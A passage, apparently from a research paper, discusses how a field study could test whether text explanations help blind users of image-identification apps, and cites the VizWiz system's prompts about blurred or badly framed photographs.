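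A field study could follow such users for long enough to see whether text explanations change what they learn, which answers they accept and what photographs they take. The study would need reliable identifications for at least a sample of the photographs, which users who rely on the app often can't provide. If the users were blind, it would also need a sighted person to check the answers. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier system, VizWiz, that let blind people send a photograph and a question to remote workers. The photographs were often blurred, tilted or badly framed, so its developers added automatic prompts about lighting, centring and distance. For such photographs, an explanation of what is wrong with the picture could be more useful than a list of the features supporting a doubtful answer.
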